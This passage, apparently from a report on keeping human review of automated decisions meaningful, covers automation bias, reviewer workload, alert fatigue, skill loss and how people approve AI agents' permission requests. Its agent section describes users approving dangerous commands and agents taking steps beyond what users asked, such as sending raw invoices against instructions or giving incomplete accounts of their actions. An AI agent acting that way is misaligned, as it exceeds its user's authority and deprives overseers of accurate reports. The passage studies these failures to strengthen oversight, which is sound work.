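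Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial record on MedPath, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them. Reviewers scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each physician was in.

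| | Unaltered advice | Errors in half the advice | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first choice of diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The second group's average includes three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group's reasoning score on the three cases with flawed advice was about 62 per cent. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

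The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. It also had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped. But training and the freedom to refuse, even together, did not protect these physicians from errors they should have been able to catch, although they had more than 12 minutes per case and no override form to fill in.

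Physicians can also leave good advice unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians trained in family, internal or emergency medicine up to six written cases, with or without access to a language model. Toma and Yusupov report median scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it.

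### A warning light beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a way to make physicians more selective about AI advice. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training again judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors for everyone. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw a *nudge*, a change to the display that steers people without restricting their choices.

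The nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel. Beside each recommendation, it showed a percentage and a coloured light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. According to the trial record on Syfrah (2026), a website that lists clinical trials, the light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100 per cent, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90 per cent, ratings of 95, 90 and 70 would average 85 and turn the light red.

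Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016), so the true effect could be large or very small. Qazi and colleagues tested the case-by-case light and the AI's average accuracy together, so we can't tell from the trial which one raised scores. It was probably the light, since stating an AI's average accuracy made no significant difference in the face-matching experiment described earlier.

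The light is also more than a nudge, because it gives physicians a second opinion on each recommendation. The researchers inserted the errors into advice that ChatGPT would otherwise have given correctly, so other models had a good chance of detecting them. But other models may well make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes unprompted, and the light may then be green beside a wrong diagnosis. An office that tests such a light should therefore include errors that leave it green, as with the defeaters described earlier.

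Errors were also far more common in the trial than they would be in most offices, which made a warning more useful. The trial ran at a single site in Lahore and included more than the 50 participants in its registered plan, which is a concern if the researchers had already seen some results when they extended the sample. The result is promising, but another team needs to repeat it before anyone treats the light as a proven safeguard.

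### After people have seen a mistake

Some decision-makers instead refuse too often. *Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it predicts better than people do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies of its causes. In one task, people played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. In another, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

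Before the paid round, participants saw how accurate the model had been, how accurate a person had been, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in every study, and in the airline task people's errors were almost twice as large. But in all four studies that compared these groups, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Seeing a person's mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person.

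Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 610 had seen the model outperform the person, yet they still tended to avoid it. Among these participants, the drop remained significant in three of the four studies. An office therefore can't count on restoring confidence after a mistake by showing that the software has the better record.

People who have not seen an algorithm fail often prefer its advice to advice from other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, told them all that the answer was 163 pounds, which was one pound too low, and let them revise their guesses. On average, people who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% among those who thought it came from other people. The preference weakened when people had to choose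 between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals relied on the algorithm less than the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Participants in the aversion studies learned the correct answer after every practice forecast, so they could see each of the model's errors. The officer who refuses the cleaner's claim may never learn that she was entitled to the money, so he can go on trusting software that is often wrong. If a newspaper then reports her case, he and his colleagues may start to override correct refusals too. An office should therefore expect staff to accept too many of the software's outputs while its errors stay hidden, and to override too many after an error draws attention. It can prepare for both problems by regularly showing staff a few checked cases, including the software's errors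 and their own, and explaining which kinds of claim the software gets wrong.

### What a little control achieves

Giving people some control over the output makes them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had 288 people forecast how students ranked on a mathematics test. The researchers offered them a model and told them it was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

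People wanted some control over the model but seemed content with very little, as the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second study, with 816 people, 47 per cent chose the model when they could not adjust it, compared with 71, 71 and 68 per cent when they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles respectively.

The researchers ran a third study, with 818 people and two rounds, to test whether this control also improved the forecasts. In the second round, participants chose their own method.

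| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model without changes | 18.20 |
| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, so the limited adjustments added nothing measurable to the model's accuracy. Unlimited adjustments reduced it. People chose their own methods here, so the groups may also have differed in skill. But in the first round the researchers assigned the methods at random, and people with unlimited adjustments again did significantly worse than the fixed model. Letting people adjust the model helped only because it made them willing to use a model they would otherwise have abandoned. An office that already requires its staff to use the software can't gain much accuracy this way, though its staff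 may be happier.

These participants had no information that the model lacked, so the study could not show how useful adjustments are when someone knows, for example, that the professor has a broken leg. A cap would be harmful in that case, because a 10-point limit would let the person lower the predicted chance of a cinema visit only from 90 to 80 per cent. An office that caps adjustments therefore needs a separate route for exceptions, such as referral to a colleague who may set the output aside.

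People were easily satisfied with the controls, which is also a danger. An officer who can move a risk score by two points may feel that he decides, even though his changes almost never alter the outcome. In the third study, 30 per cent of people who had been able to adjust the model in the first round used it without any changes in the second, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. A designer who wants people to exercise real judgement should check how often the permitted changes reverse a decision, and should not treat satisfaction with the controls as a sign that they work.

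Designers can also let people decide how the rule combines the evidence. A caseworker might give injuries a weight of 50 per cent, earlier referrals 30 and the school's concerns 20, and a computer would then apply these weights to every report. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues looked for this kind of compromise between autonomy and accuracy in *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures*. In two studies, 342 participants used real university applications to predict first-year grades and the chance of dropping out. They preferred procedures in which they set the weights or adjusted a model's predictions, and these procedures were generally slightly more accurate.

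A likely reason is consistency. A caseworker who combines the facts in her head may treat injuries as decisive on Monday and overlook them on Friday, while her rule gives the same facts the same score every time. A rule also lets colleagues see her assumptions and question them before they affect anyone. But it applies a bad assumption just as consistently, and if each caseworker has her own weights, a family's result depends on which caseworker handles the case. A team can avoid this by agreeing on one set of weights and testing it on closed cases.

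People may also want control more to protect their standing at work than to improve accuracy. *The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions*, by the same group, links the rare use of formulas in hiring to a fear that others will think less of a decision-maker who relies on one. If that is right, managers could reduce the pressure to make needless adjustments by crediting staff for gathering good information and choosing sound weights.

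### The price of friction

Designers can add effort on purpose, for example by having people record their own answer before they see the machine's. Such *friction* takes time, and how much depends heavily on where designers put it. In the earlier example of 1,000 refusals, 78 had a double payday and 60 of those were wrong. Suppose officers had to spend 40 seconds opening the payslips and entering the pay dates before they could refuse a claim. Requiring this for only the 78 claims would take 52 minutes and could prevent up to 60 errors. Requiring it for all 1,000 would take about 11 hours, and the ten extra hours would go on claims whose pay dates give no sign of a mistake.

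People also dislike friction, and the meal experiment showed that they can dislike the designs that help them most. Their annoyance leads to workarounds. Officers who must write a reason for each decision may type "agree" or paste the same sentence into every file, and those who must choose a reason from a list may take the first entry. If overriding requires a long form, an officer who wants to grant the cleaner's claim may instead change the income entered for her until the software recommends approval. She gets her money, but the record now contains a false figure and shows the officer agreeing with the software, so nobody learns that the software was wrong.

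The office can look for identical explanations, reasons that always come from the top of the list, and edits made just before a recommendation changes. If it finds them, it should ask staff what they were trying to avoid before adding another compulsory field. Often a different control will achieve the same purpose with less effort. Staff soon click through a second "Are you sure?" message without thinking, especially when such requests are frequent. Holding each refusal letter for an hour instead lets officers withdraw it if they change their minds, without taking any time from those who don't.

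## Match the number of decisions to the attention available

Good evidence and well-designed controls help only if the officer has time to use them. If an office gives one officer 500 recommended decisions in an eight-hour shift, he has about 58 seconds for each. If a proper review takes six minutes, he can review only 80 of them, or 16 per cent. If breaks and phone calls take up an hour and a half of the shift, he can review 65.

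The office can calculate how many reviewers it needs before it buys the software:

reviewers needed = cases per shift × minutes per proper review / minutes each reviewer has

Even without breaks, 500 claims at six minutes each take 50 hours, or more than six full shifts. An office that gives them all to one officer has in effect decided that most claimants won't get a review.

The office could instead employ more officers, send them fewer claims, review a sample, or openly let the software decide. The table compares these choices for software that is wrong on 25 of the 500 claims. It assumes that an officer catches 80 per cent of the errors with six minutes per claim and 15 per cent with 58 seconds. Both rates are invented, but an office could measure its own by planting known errors among the claims.

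| Arrangement | Hours of review | Errors corrected, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| One officer glances at all 500 | 8 | About 4 |
| Enough officers to read all 500 properly | 50 | 20 |
| One officer reads 80 chosen at random | 8 | About 3 |
| One officer reads the 80 most doubtful, which contain 15 of the errors | 8 | 12 |
| The software decides alone | 0 | 0 |

Glancing at every claim corrects about as many errors as reading a random sample, but only the sample gives the office a fair estimate of how often the software is wrong. Sending the officer only the doubtful claims corrects many more errors, if the office can identify those claims. If the software decides alone, the officer can spend his eight hours on complaints. At half an hour each, he could hear 16 people who have a reason to think the decision was wrong.

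### What volume does to attention

The calculation assumes that the officer's eightieth review is as good as his first. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying the problems of radar operators, asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and report the rare double steps. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. Reading claims is more varied than watching a dial, so the decline may be slower, but an office shouldn't assume there is none.

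People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe's group traced much of the effect to the criterion, *c*. People who seldom find anything need stronger evidence before they report a find, and they stop searching sooner.

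Time pressure adds to both problems. An officer with 58 seconds per claim who spends six minutes on the cleaner's payslips uses up the time for five other claims, so he will tend to skip the payslips.

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drugs that interact badly. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts. Ancker and colleagues later found that clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated ones, a decline known as *alert fatigue*.

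However, a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless, because many alerts deserve to be dismissed. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode about half of the alerts, and reviewers judged about half of those overrides appropriate. But doctors may carry the habit of dismissing alerts over to the few that matter, so a hospital may protect patients better by removing useless alerts than by adding new ones.

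### Why a better machine's errors are harder to catch

Improving the software makes its errors rarer, which strengthens the prevalence effect. The next table applies the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment, including 16 per cent when one picture in ten contained a tool, to 1,000 claims at six minutes each. The numbers are only illustrative because the experiment used pictures rather than claims.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Hours of review per error caught |
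|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 84 | 16 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 10 | 7 | 3 | 14.3 |

Claimants are better off with the second machine, since three errors reach them instead of 16. But the officer catches 70 per cent of errors instead of 84, and he reads for about 14 hours to find each one. With a machine that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, an officer who reads 80 claims a day would encounter an error once every 12 or 13 working days on average.

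The remaining errors are probably also harder to notice, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. A reviewer needs no training to question an income of £18 million, but the cleaner's refusal, with its income of £1,800, looks like hundreds of correct ones.

### Reviews that took seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, were signing far more claim denials than they could review. An algorithm called PXDX checked whether each test or procedure was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. Internal documents showed that they denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

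Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 30,000 hours at six minutes each, or about 90 doctors working full time for two months. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many such cases they had cleared.

One denial was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary, upheld that decision on appeal, and paid only after an outside reviewer disagreed. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal against a PXDX denial.

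Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, and that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. It did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, but Alan Muney, the executive whose team built the system, gave his name. He said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that reviewing each by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

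The reports do not show how many of the denials were wrong. A congressional letter to Cigna, which ProPublica also covered, said that in another group of Cigna's denials, for procedures that need advance approval, about 80 per cent of those challenged were overturned. People probably challenge the weakest denials, so the rate would likely be lower if all denials were challenged. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members sued in California, arguing that the company had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

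Muney's point about cost is a reason to automate openly, but not a reason to have doctors sign the rejections. A doctor's signature suggested to patients that someone had already read their medical record. If Cigna had instead told them that a rule had rejected their claim and asked for the record, they would have known what to challenge.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a similar report about decisions on whom to kill. Citing six Israeli intelligence officers, it described a system called Lavender that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds approving a target, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

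The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said that its systems were tools for analysts and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and outsiders have no records to check the times against, so their account remains an allegation. But a rule requiring independent examination doesn't show that analysts had time for it.

### Agents that ask for permission

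A single task given to an *AI agent* can produce dozens of decisions. An agent is software, now usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by running commands, changing files or sending messages. Many agents ask for permission before some of these steps. An officer who tells an agent to settle the cleaner's claim might have to approve opening her record, fetching her payslips, changing her recorded income, drafting a letter and sending it.

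Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current designs overload users, who must pursue their own task while judging whether each of the agent's steps is correct, safe and authorized. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, and spreads them across components that can change or disappear. To judge one request, a user has to remember the goal, the plan and everything the agent has done so far. Under this load, people take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan. Designers add to the load by building the screen around the agent's processing instead of the user's questions.

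The paper extends Bainbridge's argument to agents, claiming that the less often an agent needs correcting, the less prepared its user is to correct it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, this may produce agents that write confident, simplified summaries, which give later users even less to question.

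Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. People may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, but a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions. Better explanations and logs would help, but they can't prevent fatigue in a long session or make up for a user who doesn't know the work. Some people expect better-aligned systems to make supervision unnecessary, but Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that regulations require oversight now.

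The argument about workload is convincing because it follows from how much an agent produces and how fast people read. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't measure it. The paper's claim that overseeing agents damages people's abilities depends on evidence about skill loss, which the next section examines.

### How people respond to the requests

Most of the data come from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 97 per cent of its requests for permission but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom.

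Since most requests are harmless, people could approve 97 per cent of them and still be reading carefully. Anthropic tested this by paying 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replacing one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

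Anthropic published these figures to support a product that replaces the requests with an automatic check. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers to begin with. The real rate could therefore be considerably higher, but it would have to be several times higher for the requests to be a reliable safeguard.

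People describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every request would defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

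People who carefully review an agent's finished work aren't necessarily careful when approving its requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Code review can miss the harm these actions cause, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

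Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents did not review actions more closely either. Seventy per cent of them often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Half of all respondents said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding.

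### Asking less often

Suppose an agent sends the officer 60 requests a day, one of which he should refuse, and he has ten minutes to review them all, or ten seconds each. If the agent asks only before the six steps that pay money, change a record or send a letter, and the bad request is among them, the officer has 100 seconds for each. He should now refuse one request in six instead of one in 60, so the prevalence effect should be weaker too.

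Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits of this kind, and many users already apply them informally. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. The drawback is that nobody looks at the other 54 steps, so the office has to know in advance which steps can do harm.

Letting users decide for themselves which actions need their approval may not work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action individually. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

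The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person. But people who set rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32), and didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes they spent setting rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, so most of the harm didn't come from rules that allowed actions automatically. Perhaps people who had set rules felt protected and read the remaining requests less carefully, though the experiment can't confirm this.

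### Showing the consequence

Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so they cannot tell from the request that the file contains raw invoices.

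The researchers compared four kinds of approval screen, with 20 volunteers using each. The table shows three of them. The log listed the user's instructions and every earlier step in order. The summary screen contained the same facts but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The last column is calculated from the approval rates.

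| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median seconds | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the next step | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 | 1.26 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 | 1.60 |
| Summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 | 1.77 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. It is uncertain whether the summary helped further. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with it, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than in ordinary work, so people were probably more alert than usual.

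Reviewing 60 requests a day takes about 16 minutes with the short description and about 33 with the summary. The office can spare the extra time more easily if it also reduces the number of requests. The office should build the summary from a record of what the agent did, because the agent's own account may leave out the step that matters.

### Grouping requests

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting the agent finish a sensible unit of work and then show all the changes together. An officer who sees the cleaner's new income beside the draft refusal can notice that they conflict, which he might miss if he approved them 20 minutes apart.

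But the agent has already acted by the time he reviews the group, so grouping suits drafts and other changes he can undo, not payments or sent letters. Later steps can also build on an early mistake. If the agent misreads the payslips at step 3 of 20 and he checks only at the end, the remaining 17 steps are based on that mistake. If he checks after every five steps, he makes four checks and loses at most five steps' work.

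According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most current agents leave checking to the end. Salerno and colleagues report that the study's 48 participants preferred to confirm at intermediate points. Groups of decisions also have to stay small, because 55 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues found large changes or changes across several files difficult to review. Cigna's doctors received denials in groups of 50, which only made signing faster.

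### Breaks, rotation and automatic checks

Giving the officer a ten-minute break every hour takes 80 minutes from his shift, so he can review about 67 claims instead of 80. He will catch as many errors as before only if the breaks raise his catch rate by a fifth, for example from 60 to 72 per cent. A rise that large is plausible if his attention collapses in the afternoon, and the office can measure it.

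Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, including between doing the same work with and without AI, and dividing long or high-stakes tasks among several people. Rotation relieves monotony, but each handover takes time and loses some knowledge of the case. Rotation works better for a queue of separate claims than for one long agent task, where the new person has to learn what has already happened.

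An office can also have software check the agent's requests and involve people only in those it stops. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Combining the check with human review would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, and people would still have had to answer every request. These are the company's own results, on commands that were clearly dangerous. An automatic check may do worse on subtle mistakes like the one in the cleaner's claim. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

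## Keep the skills that judgement needs

If an office sends its officers fewer claims, they have more time for each one but get less practice. An officer who has stopped working out incomes himself may no longer see what is wrong with the cleaner's income figure.

Skill loss can reinforce itself. Suppose the software takes over the income calculations. At first the officer still knows how to average uneven wages and notices when the software gets them wrong. A year later he is slower and less sure of the rule, so he misses more errors. Nobody tells him about them, so the software seems to have improved, and he checks it less. Bainbridge described the first part of this loop, the loss of unused skills, in 1983.

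The formula for final accuracy shows how much the decline can matter. Suppose the software is right 90 per cent of the time and the officer wrongly overrides 4 per cent of its right answers. If he catches 40 per cent of its errors, final accuracy is 90.4 per cent, slightly better than the software alone. If he later catches only 20 per cent, final accuracy falls to 88.4 per cent, and the office would get better decisions without his review.

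### Losing a skill, never learning it, and doubting it

New officers who have only ever read the software's totals never acquire the skill that experienced officers can lose, and nobody may notice while the software is running. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* cites a medical editorial that similarly suggested detection aids could become a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until somebody takes the aids away.

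Other people keep a skill but stop trusting it, like the participants in the heart-sound study whose confidence fell while their accuracy held up.

An office can tell these problems apart by testing people without the software. It should compare experienced officers' results with their own earlier ones, and new officers' results with those of earlier recruits at the same stage. If people are often right but unsure of themselves, showing them their record may help more than extra training.

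The tests have to take place without the aid, because people who perform badly with it may still have the skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent with the AI. The same readers worked under both conditions, so the gap reflects how they searched when they had prompts rather than a loss of ability.

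### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived,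 to give doctors time to get used to it.

Unaided adenoma detection fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

This is a direct measure of unaided performance on real patients, but it compares two periods that also differed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that busier and more tired doctors may find fewer adenomas. He also questions whether doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months,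 and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight points. Yet the doctors in Poland found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, a lower share than without it a few months earlier. Perhaps they had come to search less carefully even with the AI's help, but the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, for reasons that adjusting for age and sex did not capture. The Polish team described its work as "hypothesis-generating" in its reply to letters about the study, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025).

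*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Over 5,013 examinations, the researchers recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require laboratory results.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
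|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (growths of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (growths of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the odds ran from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. A decline as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, though the two studies counted different things. The evidence for the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

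Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. This would fit a change of habit better than a lost skill. A doctor used to waiting for a marker may search less actively on days without the AI, and search properly again once it has gone for good. However, the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

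*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline in unaided detection, in 4,712 examinations over three years at one centre. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved. But three more years of experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

Sánchez rates the evidence for skill loss in colonoscopy as a "signal", meaning a finding that needs confirmation. The label fits the Polish study, which is the only direct evidence the review identified, and the other two studies further weaken the case for lasting loss. Toma and Yusupov warn that automating simple cases will lead to "rapid expertise atrophy", but they argue this without measuring it.

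### Surveys and single sessions

Much of the concern about AI and thinking rests on studies that did not follow anyone's skill over time. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly, and collected 936 examples of its use. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. The answers are people's own accounts of their effort at one point in time. Someone who trusts an AI to write a routine email may be right to think less about that email, and can still think hard about something else.

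Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered accuracy by about 15 points when they were wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

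Each participant did only one session, so the experiments show how readily people follow a chatbot but not whether they get worse at puzzles over time. It is also hard to tell surrender from reasonable trust in these experiments, because people gained more from the chatbot's right answers than they lost from its wrong ones.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises research that comes closer to the feedback loop. People whose aid gave them direct answers, instead of helping them to deliberate, tended to rely on it more over time. When the aid was later wrong, this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures. The participants also still had the aid, so they may have stopped checking its answers without losing the ability to check them.

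### Learning with the answer at hand

The evidence that people fail to learn a skill is more direct. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone took a quiz without AI straight afterwards, and the assisted group averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The assisted group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

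The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score well, while those who handed it the whole task tended to score badly. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the keener learners may have asked for more explanations.

AI help doesn't always prevent learning. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught programming to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, half of whom could use an AI code generator. The learners with the generator completed more of the exercises, and a week later they did about as well as the others when nobody had AI. After each exercise, all the learners had to modify code by hand, which may have made those with the generator study what it had written.

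Both experiments measured skill directly by testing people without AI, but only over an hour or a few weeks. An office will find out only later whether recruits who start with the software catch up.

### What airlines do

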